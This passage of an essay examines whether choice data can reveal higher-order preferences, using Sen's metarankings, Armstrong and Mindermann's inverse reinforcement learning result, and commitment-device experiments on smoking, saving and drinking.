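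| Outcome | Years (Nadia, partner) | Selfish | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Only Nadia confesses | 0, 12 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| Both confess | 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Only her partner confesses | 12, 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With the selfish ordering, Nadia does better by confessing whatever her partner does, since 0 is better than 2 and 10 is better than 12. If her partner reasons the same way, they each serve 10 years instead of 2. With the assurance ordering, she wants to do whatever her partner does. If q is the probability that her partner stays silent, staying silent averages 12 − 10q for her and confessing averages 10 − 5q. Lower is better, so she should stay silent if q is above 0.4. The ordering is named for this need for assurance about the other person. With the other-regarding ordering, she stays silent whatever her partner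 does, because 5 is better than 18 and 12 is better than 25.

Nadia can also rank the three orderings themselves, which gives a metaranking. She might think it best to have the other-regarding ordering, next best to have the assurance ordering and worst to have the selfish one, as Sen thought a moral ranking could go. A metaranking need not cover every possible ordering. A complete one would be hard to form, because four outcomes can be put in strict order in 24 ways, and those 24 orderings can be ranked in about 6 × 10²³ ways.

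Nadia may still confess if she is frightened and thinks only of her own sentence. She would then be acting on the ordering she ranks lowest. This doesn't contradict her metaranking, because her choice depends on how she ranks prison sentences at that moment, while her metaranking compares ways of ranking them. The smoker is in the same situation, but with two orderings instead of three.

Sen also pointed out that people can act on an ordering that is not their own. If Nadia and her partner are both selfish but both act as if they were other-regarding, each serves 2 years instead of 10, which is better by their own selfish standard. Nadia could therefore want to act on the other-regarding ordering without wanting to have it. She might rank that ordering highest because she wants to be someone who cares about her partner, or because she wants them both to behave as if they cared.

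Ji objects that what Sen and the economist Albert Hirschman called a ranking of preferences was technically a first-order preference over numbers, with higher numbers standing for more moral outcomes. This is a fair criticism of any model that gives each ordering a moral score and assumes that people want a high score. But a metaranking need not be moral, since Sen thought it could also express a wish to like vegetarian food more or to enjoy smoking less, and a person can have such a wish without thinking that the taste they want is morally better.

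### Is this only a first-order preference about one's own mind?

The smoker's table suggests a more general objection. It contains a single ranking of four complete situations, each of which includes a fact about what he wants. His second-order preference follows from that ranking, just as his preference for smoking does. Perhaps, then, a higher-order preference is just a first-order preference over possible worlds, where a world includes the contents of one's own mind. Wanting to be free of a craving would then be the same kind of preference as wanting to be free of a headache.

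This seems right as a point about representation, because if a world includes a complete description of someone's preferences, a ranking of worlds can include any view he has about them. It also means that an observer weighing a patient's wishes could count one of them twice, for example by giving extra weight to the smoker's dislike of wanting to smoke when he had already considered that dislike in deciding to smoke. The same could be true of the cautious patient, if she refused risky treatments after considering how much she would dislike having been timid again.

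The philosopher Sören Halldén attempted a stronger reduction, which would let an observer calculate a person's second-order preferences from his first-order ones. Ji retells his thought experiment. A man prefers orange juice to grape juice, grape juice to water, and water to petrol. He needs brain surgery that will leave him unable to discriminate either between water and petrol or between the two juices, and the surgeon asks which preference he would like to keep. He would obviously keep the preference for water over petrol. Halldén's rule is that a preference is more worth having the further apart its two options are in value:

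v(water) − v(petrol) > v(orange juice) − v(grape juice)

An observer can test this inequality without measuring v directly. Rearranging the terms shows that it holds when the man would rather toss a coin between water and grape juice than between orange juice and petrol.

Halldén's rule gives a sensible answer for someone satisfied with his tastes. But, as Ji points out, it assumes that the preferences he has are already the ideal ones. Under the rule, the more strongly the smoker prefers smoking, the more that preference is worth to him, even though he would like to be rid of it. To describe him, a theory needs a separate ranking of what he thinks he should prefer.

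Ji's own model has one. It calls this ideal ranking v and gives the act of choosing x from a menu A the value

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where r(A) is a reference option on the menu against which the person judges the choice. Suppose a drinker's ideal ranking gives coffee 5 and beer 1, and both are on offer. If he measures himself against the best option, choosing coffee is worth 0 and choosing beer is worth −4. If he measures himself against the worst, they are worth 4 and 0. Coffee comes out 4 ahead either way, because the reference term is the same for everything on one menu. Ji concludes that when the menu is fixed, nothing in a person's behaviour distinguishes a second-order preference of this kind from a first-order preference for coffee. Jeffrey's smoker, who only ever chooses between smoking and abstaining, is in exactly that position.

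This result concerns preferences in a narrow sense. In Ji's usage, to prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one had it, which differs from wanting to have a desire. A killer who has decided never to kill may still wish he did not want to kill. Similarly, a woman may be upset that the dishes are dirty, that her husband chose not to wash them, or that he dislikes washing them even when he does it willingly. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) sets out a newer version of the model that separates an evaluator's preference for outcomes from her second-order preference, but it still relies on what choices reveal. It therefore covers the first two complaints better than the third, which is about what the husband feels.

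### Being paid to want something

Even a complete ranking of preferences can leave out why someone ranks them as he does. Suppose a researcher who studies craving offers Paul, who has never smoked, £10,000 if a reliable brain scan on Friday shows that he prefers smoking to abstaining. He does not have to smoke. Paul needs the money, so he would rather have the preference than not:

A ≻ S

(S ≻ A) ≻ (A ≻ S)

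These are the smoker's two lines with the letters swapped. Paul wants, on reflection, to prefer smoking, but he clearly doesn't endorse that preference. He sees nothing good in cigarettes and would be glad to lose the craving on Saturday. Endorsing a preference must therefore involve more than wanting, on reflection, to have it.

A second-order volition, Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to move one to act, is not enough either. Its absence seems to explain the difference in Paul's case, because Paul, like the therapist with addicted patients, does not want the craving to move him to act. But if the researcher paid only if the craving led Paul to smoke one cigarette, Paul would have a second-order volition and still see nothing good in smoking.

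A better test is whether someone would still want the preference without its side effects. If Paul were going to receive the £10,000 whatever the scan showed, he would no longer want the craving. The smoker would probably still want to prefer abstaining if someone paid him the same amount either way. But some smokers would fail the test. A man who wants to be rid of his craving only because it interrupts his work might lose interest in changing if a pill stopped the interruptions. That result seems right, since he objects to the interruptions and may not object to smoking itself.

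The two cases differ in the reason for the second-order preference. Paul wants the craving for what having it will bring him, while the smoker wants to prefer abstaining because he thinks abstaining is better. People can also value a preference as part of being a certain sort of person. The cautious patient does this if she simply admires boldness, and this too seems to be endorsement. So to endorse a preference, someone must want to have it or act on it at least partly because she values its object or values being a person who has it, not just for its useful side effects.

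A defender of the reduction can reply that the worlds only need more detail. If they vary the payment separately from the craving, Paul will rank "no craving, £10,000" above "craving, £10,000", which shows that he doesn't want the craving for its own sake. This answers much of the objection, but it relies on comparisons that people rarely face, and it still leaves out people's reasons. Two patients might both wish to be bolder and give the same ranking of all treatments and frames of mind, one because she believes risky operations are usually worth it and the other because she admires brave people. If a surgeon showed them that such operations seldom help, the first would have a reason to give up her wish and the second might not. Someone deciding for either patient would want to know why she wishes to be bolder.

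### Idealised preferences

Many philosophers and economists try to avoid these complications by asking what a person would prefer under better conditions. Railton imagines a fully informed version of the person. Others add calm reflection, freedom from pressure or enough time to think. Proponents hope that such conditions will remove mistakes and leave a single ordering that a surrogate or a policymaker can follow.

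Someone has to choose the conditions under which a preference counts as ideal. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that requirements such as full information and rational reflection are themselves meta-preferences, their term for preferences over preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are excited or moved, and would distrust what they wanted after a week alone with the evidence. A cautious patient might choose the safe treatment after quiet study and the risky one after an evening with people who had survived the operation. Facts about the treatments cannot determine which of these rankings is ideal. That depends on which way of forming a preference she trusts, or someone else trusts on her behalf.

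The argument is weaker for some conditions than for others. If a man wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, but it holds petrol, correcting him requires no theory of how preferences should be formed, because the correction serves the desire for water he already has. Requiring calmness can't be defended this way, since a calm person and an excited one may know all the same facts. Even requiring full information is debatable if the information has to be vivid. A film of an operation gives a patient true information, but it may also frighten her out of a choice she has good reason to make, and she might sensibly prefer to decide without seeing it.

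People also care about how they came to have a preference, even one they are pleased with. Franklin and colleagues, who focus on recommender systems and other AI that can change what users want, call these attitudes "preference-change preferences". They argue that people have strong reason to want their preferences to change in ways that are not manipulative, and they treat learning and deliberate work on one's own character as acceptable. Someone might be glad to become bolder by talking to other patients but object if an advertiser made her bolder without her noticing. A metaranking of the orderings alone would not distinguish these two cases. To represent her view, it would have to rank each ordering together with its history.

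Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. A man who loves pop music and faintly wishes he preferred opera has little reason to spend every Saturday at the opera. Neither Jeffrey's two lines nor Sen's metarankings show how strongly a person holds the preferences in them. Jeffrey's desirabilities can represent strength, but only once someone has found their numerical values.

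## The argument that choices cannot reveal higher-order preferences

An observer who wanted numerical values like Jeffrey's would normally start from what people choose. If a nurse regularly gives up £40 to avoid a night shift, avoiding it is probably worth at least £40 to her. It is less clear that any record of her choices could show what she thinks of her own preferences. A short argument concludes that none could:

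1. Choice data record which option a person took from which set of options.
2. Two people can make identical choices from every such set and still differ in which of their preferences they endorse.
3. A method whose only input is those data gives the same output for both people.
4. So such a method cannot tell which preferences a person endorses.

Frankfurt's three addicts, who all take the drug but differ in which desires they want to act on, illustrate the second premise. It is harder to say how common such cases are and how often an observer has only choice data.

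### Two smokers with the same record

Suppose two men smoked on the same 90 of the last 100 days. The willing smoker enjoys cigarettes and is glad to be a smoker. The unwilling smoker wants his desire to abstain to guide what he does, but on most days his desire to smoke is stronger. An observer who lists the days on which each man smoked has two identical lists.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. For simplicity, suppose that a smoker of either kind smokes on any given day with probability 0.9, whatever he did on the other days. The likelihood is then the same for "he is willing" and "he is unwilling":

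0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the observer's odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. That ratio is 1 here, so his odds don't change. If he was 70% sure that a smoker was unwilling, he is still 70% sure. More data would improve his estimate of how often each man smokes, reducing its standard error from about 3 percentage points after 100 days to 0.3 after 10,000, but the ratio of the likelihoods would still be 1.

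This is a limit of the evidence, so a better model would not remove it. A logistic regression with three weights and a neural network with a trillion parameters are both functions, so each gives the same output for the same input. Either might predict the next day's smoking as well as anyone could. If its training included books about addiction, the network might also explain at length how willing and unwilling smokers differ. It still could not tell from these two men's identical lists which of them smokes willingly, though a page from each man's diary might be enough.

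### Sen on revealed preference

In *Rational Fools*, Sen makes a related objection to theorists of revealed preference, who define your personal utility as a number that is higher for whatever your choices show you prefer. By this definition, anyone who chooses consistently is maximising their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older theories of utility at least defined preference independently of choice, for example in terms of pleasure, and derived choices from it.

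Sen argued that the revealed preference approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because choices are not the only source of information about what people prefer. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one.

He thought the theory had content, since inconsistent choices could in principle refute it. But he pointed out that inconsistency is hard to establish in practice, because people like variety and their tastes change. The ten days on which each smoker abstained could reflect lapses from a settled preference, changes of mind or a taste for the occasional day off.

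Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued that the whole rationale of the revealed-preference approach is its assumption that choices reveal preferences. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, examines what choices can still reveal if people have two kinds of motive. Each person has one ordering based on her own utility and another, her meta-preference, based on reasons she shares with the rest of a group. If she chooses x over y, either ordering or both could explain the choice. Silva-Leander can still infer that neither ordering strictly favours y, but only by assuming that someone whose orderings conflict will choose both options, as a person might on different days. An addict who takes a drug every day and always wishes he did not would violate that assumption, and an observer relying on it would wrongly conclude that he had no wish to abstain.

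### Goals and decision procedures

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem has no unique solution unless the observer assumes something about how rational the person is.

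They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, represents her goals by giving a score to each action in each situation. The planner, p, is her decision procedure, including all her biases and weaknesses, and it turns goals into behaviour. If π is the complete list of what she does in every situation, then

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. The theorem states that for every π and every R, some p makes this equation true, so behaviour alone does not rule out any goals. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever the goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would not help.

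Suppose a smoker always carries cigarettes. He smokes on the 90 days when he drinks coffee at work and abstains on the 10 days when the coffee machine is broken. The table shows three pairs, each made up of a goal and a procedure, and each pair produces exactly this behaviour.

| | What he does | Willing smoker | Unwilling smoker | Willing smoker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on coffee days | Smokes | Smoke +1, abstain −1 | Smoke −1, abstain +1 | Smoke −1, abstain +1 |
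| Scores on other days | Abstains | Smoke −1, abstain +1 | Smoke −1, abstain +1 | Smoke +1, abstain −1 |
| Decision procedure | | Take the higher score | Take the higher score, but always smoke after coffee | Take the lower score |

The willing smoker likes a cigarette with coffee and sees no point in one without it. The unwilling smoker never wants to smoke, but coffee brings on a craving he cannot resist. The craving is part of the willing smoker's goal, but it is a fault in the procedure by which the unwilling smoker pursues his goals. Deciding whether to assign a smoker's craving to his goal or to his procedure is therefore close to deciding whether he endorses it. The two decisions are not quite the same, since Huckleberry Finn's loyalty to Jim might be one of his goals even though he disowns it.

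The last column is absurd because it describes a man who wants to smoke only when he has had no coffee and who always does the opposite of what he wants. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone like this, who consistently minimises her happiness because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. Her choices are consistent, so a revealed preference theorist would infer a preference ordering that is the reverse of her real one.

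Scientists usually reject absurd theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones, but this principle, Occam's razor, does not help much here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Any goal and procedure that together produce a person's behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In one, the goal scores every action zero and the procedure is just a list of what the person does. In another, the goal scores +1 for whatever she does and the procedure is to choose the highest-scoring action.

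A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to describe her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strongly irrelevant numbers affect her, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Even if an observer found the realistic account, reversing the signs of both the goal and the procedure would give another account that predicts the same behaviour and is almost as short. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

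In the table, the willing smoker's procedure is shorter than the unwilling smoker's because it has no exception for coffee. An observer who always preferred the simplest account would therefore class both men as willing smokers or as reversed smokers. He would never class anyone as unwilling, because a goal that rewards whatever a person does fits anyone's behavior.

The result about simplicity is less secure than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right account of a person is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also conjecture that realistic accounts are complex, based on evidence of how varied human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

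*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, explains why this is worse than the ordinary underdetermination of scientific theories. Suppose invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make identical predictions, so no observation could favor one over the other, but physicists would lose nothing by using either. Preferences are different because people act on their beliefs about what others want. A friend who believed the table's second account of the smoker would hide his cigarettes, and one who believed the first would buy him more. A commenter adds that an observer could even count never having tried heroin as a mistake, on the grounds that people who try it usually want more.

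### Assuming that people are rational

To infer more, an observer needs assumptions that cannot be derived from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, because we often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

They give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except one particular pair of tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. If she wants money, the call suggests that she trusts the odds. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, the call suggests that she has judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand. We could probably find out which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but only by assuming that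 she wants the same thing in both hands and is not confused in one of them.

Revealed preference rests on the assumption that people always choose what they most prefer. Many programs use a looser version called noisy rationality, in which a person's chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Each of our two smokers is nine times as likely to smoke as to abstain, so on this model both men value smoking over abstaining by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. The model treats the ten days of abstinence as random errors, even though those were the days on which the unwilling smoker succeeded.

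With better assumptions, choices could reveal a preference and a mistake together. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show how this can work if the observer starts where it is obvious what the person wants. Someone who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times can take one of two bets on the next toss. The first pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, for an average of $102.50. The second pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, for an average of $105. She takes the first. If she wants as much money as possible on average, she must think the chance of tails is more than about 54%. After three tails she makes the opposite error, so she evidently believes that whichever side has not come up is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

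The observer can now use her mistake to infer which fruit she prefers. After three heads she chooses a gamble that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails over one that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is in effect choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples, so she must like oranges more. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that a determined theorist could explain all her choices without any mistake, by supposing that she just enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. They think a mistake is the better explanation because economists can also use it to make predictions in new cases.

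A suitable starting point is harder to find for the smokers. Nearly everyone wants more money rather than less, but whether a particular smoker wants to be a smoker is the question in dispute. Kőszegi and Rabin think economists could study when addiction is a mistake. They cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, with real money and real drugs. Satiated addicts paid significantly less than deprived ones, although the future situation was the same for both groups. The addicts were apparently bad at predicting their cravings when they were not having them. But this is a mistake about the future, and someone who is happy to be an addict could also make it.

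Some economists apply rationality assumptions more widely. They treat decisions that break a defensible standard of rational choice as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without errors in her reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* critically examines this approach. The result depends heavily on the standard. If rational patients maximise their expected health, some of the cautious patient's nine refusals were probably mistakes, and her wish to be bolder starts to seem insightful. If rational patients may give risk whatever weight they like, the refusals express her preferences. Her ten decisions are compatible with both interpretations, and an observer could adopt either without learning what she thought of her own caution.

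### When endorsement leaves traces

The second premise of the argument is only that two people *can* make identical choices and differ in what they endorse. One such pair is enough to show that choice data do not always reveal what a person endorses. The data would be useless only if such pairs were common. But unwilling smokers hesitate, regret the last cigarette, and try to quit, so most of them probably do not behave exactly like willing smokers.

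Some of these traces are themselves choices. Suppose that over 100 days 30% of unwilling smokers buy nicotine patches, while 2% of willing smokers do, perhaps for a long flight. If an observer starts at even odds and learns that a man bought patches, the probability that the man is unwilling rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%. If the man bought none, it falls only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.98), or about 42%. Under these made-up but plausible figures, buying patches is strong evidence that a smoker disowns his habit, while not buying them is weak evidence that he endorses it.

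In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) looked for something similar in the laboratory. They gave participants a financial incentive to report truthfully which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries, and when their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. In a shorter online experiment, such mistakes correlated with response time, so a choice that someone would disown may sometimes be recognisable before she disowns it.

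This is encouraging, but a rule about lotteries is easier to endorse than a way of living, and participants could correct their choices immediately. The unwilling smoker has reconsidered thousands of times and still smokes. Hesitation is also ambiguous, since people may choose slowly because the options seem about equally good. Buying nicotine patches is ambiguous too, since a man may do it to save money or please his wife without minding the craving.

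A defender of the second premise can also point to people who have stopped trying to resist a preference they dislike. Someone who has repeatedly failed to quit smoking may no longer buy patches or throw out his cigarettes, although he dislikes his craving as much as ever. His recent choices could be identical to those of a contented smoker, and only a record of his earlier attempts to quit would distinguish them. The premise is therefore most plausible when the record of choices is short, or when the person never believed he could do anything about the preference he disowns.

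Real records also contain far fewer choices than the premise assumes, because nobody faces every possible set of options. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people actually encounter, which makes rare but important situations such as emergencies hard to model. Years of a patient's purchases and appointments may include no decision like the one her doctors now have to make.

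### What data on other people can add

The third premise holds for any method that uses only one person's choices. However, developers usually train models on data from many people, some of whom may have answered questions about what they endorse.

Suppose researchers collect the smoking records of several thousand people and ask each person whether they want to lose the desire to smoke. Among daily smokers, 55% say yes. Among those who abstained on about one day in ten, 80% say yes, perhaps because many of the breaks were attempts to quit. A model trained on these data could use a new person's record to estimate the probability that they are an unwilling smoker. Its estimates could be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the people it assigns a probability of 80% are unwilling. So choices can carry information about higher-order preferences once someone has established how the two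 are related.

But the model would output 80% for both the willing and the unwilling smoker, so the survey changes the estimate without distinguishing the two men. The observer can learn from their choices only because other smokers answered a question in words. Silva-Leander suggests a prior that assumes, without further information, that a choice is equally likely to come from either kind of motive. This prior needs no survey, but it reflects ignorance about motives and would also give both smokers the same number.

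Large language models may provide population regularities of this sort without a new survey each time. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which they would prefer for themselves. The lives differed in income, length, work hardship and other respects. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, and the researchers estimate that it matched the majority preference in roughly 86 to 92% of pairs. They ran the model before the human results were published, so it could not have copied them.

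These were first-order preferences between lives, and Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether a model can reveal a specific individual's preferences. A similar study could ask people which of their own preferences they would keep. If a model predicted those answers well, its predictions would give a surrogate a reasonable starting point for a patient nobody knew anything about, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether that particular patient was proud of their caution.

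### What the definition of choice data leaves out

Much of the argument's force comes from its first premise, which is partly a matter of definition. If choice data contain only the options and the one the person took, they exclude everything she says. If the recorded options are only things like smoking and abstaining, the data also exclude choices about which options to have later, such as asking a friend to keep one's cigarettes.

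An observer need not rely on choices alone. Rubinstein and Salant describe a manager who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the one on top without reading either. An observer who records only the names will conclude that the manager prefers the candidate who comes earlier in the alphabet. One who also records the position of the files, and sees what happens when someone shuffles them, will discover that the manager picks whichever file is on top. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists should include such information in their models whenever they can observe it. The same reasoning applies to how long a person took to decide, whether she came back to change her mind, and what she said afterward.

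The argument still establishes a narrower conclusion, which is that a method will give two people the same probability of endorsing a preference if they match in everything it receives about them. Its most accurate guess is whatever is true of most people with that record. If 80% of smokers with a given record are unwilling, the best policy is to guess "unwilling" every time, which is wrong for one smoker in five. This limit may hardly matter for everyday tastes, because nearly everyone who regularly orders tea is presumably content to like it. It matters most when many people act on a preference and many of them regret having it.

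Caution about medical treatment may well be one of these. Another patient could have refused the same nine treatments, accepted the same tenth, and been proud of her caution for twenty years. A program fitted only to those decisions would give both women a 90% chance of refusing the next risky treatment, and it could be right about both. It would need more information, such as what the first patient's sister remembers, to detect that only one of them wished she were braver.

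## What choosing to restrict oneself reveals

People choose which options they will have later, as well as which to take now. A smoker can leave his cigarettes with a friend, and a gambler can ask a casino to ban him. Someone who gives up an option he could simply have declined seems to distrust what he would do with it. Many economists therefore think that choices can show a person to be at odds with his own desires, as long as the observer looks at choices that restrict later options. The argument that choices cannot reveal higher-order preferences works best when smoking and abstaining are the only options on record.

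*Temptation and Self Control* (Dean, 2022), a set of lecture slides, explains why economists prefer to infer self-control problems from people's choices to restrict themselves. Smoking alone does not show a self-control problem, because some people may enjoy it enough to outweigh the harm. If a smoker says he wants to quit but keeps smoking, it is unclear why we should trust his words over his behavior. If he quits and starts again, his tastes may have changed. These explanations fit less well when a drinker asks for a drug that will make him violently ill if he drinks, because someone happy with how much he drank would have no reason to ask for it.

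### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

Economists study such decisions as preferences over menus, where a menu is a set of options from which the person will choose later. On the standard view, a menu is exactly as good as its best option, so adding options never makes it worse. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, kept the assumption that extra options never make a menu worse, but allowed a combined menu to be strictly better than either of its parts. A diner who does not yet know whether she will want fish or pasta tonight may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish or only pasta.

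Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, used the same framework for people who prefer the shorter menu. They give each option x two values. The first, u(x), is how good the person considers it when she can commit herself in advance. The second, v(x), is how much it tempts her when the time comes. A menu A is then worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where each maximum is over everything on the menu. She picks the option with the highest sum of u and v. From that sum she loses the value of the strongest temptation on the menu, whether or not she gives in to it. If she picks something less tempting than the most tempting option, the gap between their v values is her cost of self-control.

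Suppose Clara gives a salad u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only the salad is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5, and one with only the burger 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If both are on offer, the salad's sum is 5 and the burger's is 4, so she orders the salad, but the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3. She eats salad whether or not the restaurant serves burgers, so her lunches look like those of someone with no interest in burgers. Only her choice of restaurant shows that she struggles to resist them.

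If the burger tempts her more, with v = 4, its sum rises to 6 and she orders it. The menu with both is then worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as a menu with only the burger. The table compares these two versions of Clara with two diners who feel no temptation.

| Diner | Salad (u, v) | Burger (u, v) | Salad only | Both | Burger only | Eats, given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untroubled salad eater | 5, 0 | 2, 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Salad |
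| Clara, resisting | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Salad |
| Clara, giving in | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Burger |
| Contented burger eater | 2, 0 | 5, 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Burger |

The first two diners eat the same lunch, and so do the last two, but all four rank the three menus differently. In *Temptation*, a survey of this literature, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) make the same point about a person who struggles to control his calories. When he eats, he behaves like someone who enjoys rich food, but he avoids menus that contain it. The diners in the last two rows of the table correspond to the unwilling and the willing smoker, so in this model an observer can tell the two apart by the menus they choose.

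He could even measure the struggle by finding the gamble between the two one-dish menus that Clara regards as equal to the two-dish menu. When she resists, that gamble gives her the salad-only menu with probability 1/3 and the burger-only menu with probability 2/3, since 5/3 + 4/3 = 3. He would learn that the struggle lowers the value of the two-dish menu by two-thirds of the difference between the two meals. When she gives in, he learns less from her ranking of the three menus, because it would be the same for any v of 3 or more.

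Gul and Pesendorfer proved that their formula describes exactly those people whose preferences over menus satisfy four conditions. Three adapt the usual requirements for rational choice under risk. Under the fourth, Set Betweenness, a person who likes menu A at least as much as menu B must rank the combined menu no higher than A and no lower than B. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged that real temptation might break this rule. A diner might cope with burgers at one restaurant and cake at another, but rank a restaurant with both below either of them because the temptations add up. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that Set Betweenness rules out plausible kinds of temptation. This is a fairly minor defect for an observer of higher-order preferences, since a diner whose temptations add up still shows them by the restaurants she avoids.

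More importantly, the same menu choices fit different accounts of why people make them. In the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 theory, a person's preferences at lunchtime differ from her preferences in the morning, so in the morning she tries to restrict what she can choose later. Gul and Pesendorfer note that when a person never resists temptation, Strotz's theory and theirs predict the same behaviour. On their account, Clara is plainly better off without the burger, but on Strotz's, her morning preferences have overridden her lunchtime ones, and we still need a reason why they should.

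*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on making AI systems and institutions serve what people value, makes a similar complaint about attempts to repair revealed preference. Some welfare economists set aside choices made under addiction, for example, but the preferences themselves do not determine which conditions disqualify a choice. That takes a separate judgement, such as treating the morning as the time when Clara sees clearly, which is usually sensible. But while Huckleberry Finn still believed that he ought to turn Jim in, he might have asked a companion to hold him to it, and an observer using the formula would then have classed his loyalty to Jim as a temptation.

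### Do people restrict themselves?

The model's most distinctive prediction is the resisting version of Clara, who pays to avoid a temptation she would have resisted anyway. The economist Séverine Toussaert looked for such people in a laboratory experiment, published in 2018 as *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*. Her participants had to do a tedious task, and the temptation was to read a story during it. She first had them rank menus that did or did not give access to the story. She then used a random procedure to decide which menu they got, so some people who had wanted the story out of reach had to face it. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as resisting Clara would, and nearly all of those who then faced the choice did not read the story.

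This is good evidence that menu choices can reveal a struggle that isn't visible in later choices. However, reading a story is a mild temptation and has no bearing on a person's character.

In another laboratory study, reported by Lipman and Pesendorfer, Marco Casari offered people $100 at one date or $110 at a later one. 65% of them reversed their choice depending on how far off the payments were. Casari then let the people who reversed commit to the later payment. When committing was free, 61.5% did so, but when it cost $2, only 17.9% did.

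Field experiments deal with weightier desires. In one of the best known, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount the client chose. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the restriction, yet 202 of them (28.4%) opened one. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group offered the account than in the control group, a difference of 81 percentage points relative to savings before the experiment.

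The survey had also included hypothetical questions about waiting for money. Women whose answers showed more impatience about the near future than the distant future were significantly more likely to open the account, as one would expect if they wanted protection from their own impatience. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. But clients may also lock money away for other reasons, such as keeping it from relatives who would ask for it. The bank also encouraged clients to name a purpose for their savings, and Ashraf and colleagues accept that this may have helped them save.

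In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account into which they could deposit their own money for six months. At the end, they took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account accepted, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. The difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months.

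If the offer changed nothing for the smokers who turned it down, an effect of 3 percentage points across the group means roughly 27 points among the 11% who accepted. *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reports that 66% of those who accepted still failed to quit. It adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money at stake and how much from collectors' frequent visits to some clients to pick up deposits. Whatever the cause, a contented smoker would rarely risk his savings on a urine test.

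Demand for self-imposed restrictions can be higher when people do not have to risk their own savings. Frank Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) describes a three-week experiment with 229 low-income workers in India. Some received payments that depended on passing a breathalyser test, which made them more sober during the day and raised their savings by about 50%. More than half of participants were willing to give up money to have their payments depend on sobriety. Someone who only wanted the money would have taken the larger, unconditional payment.

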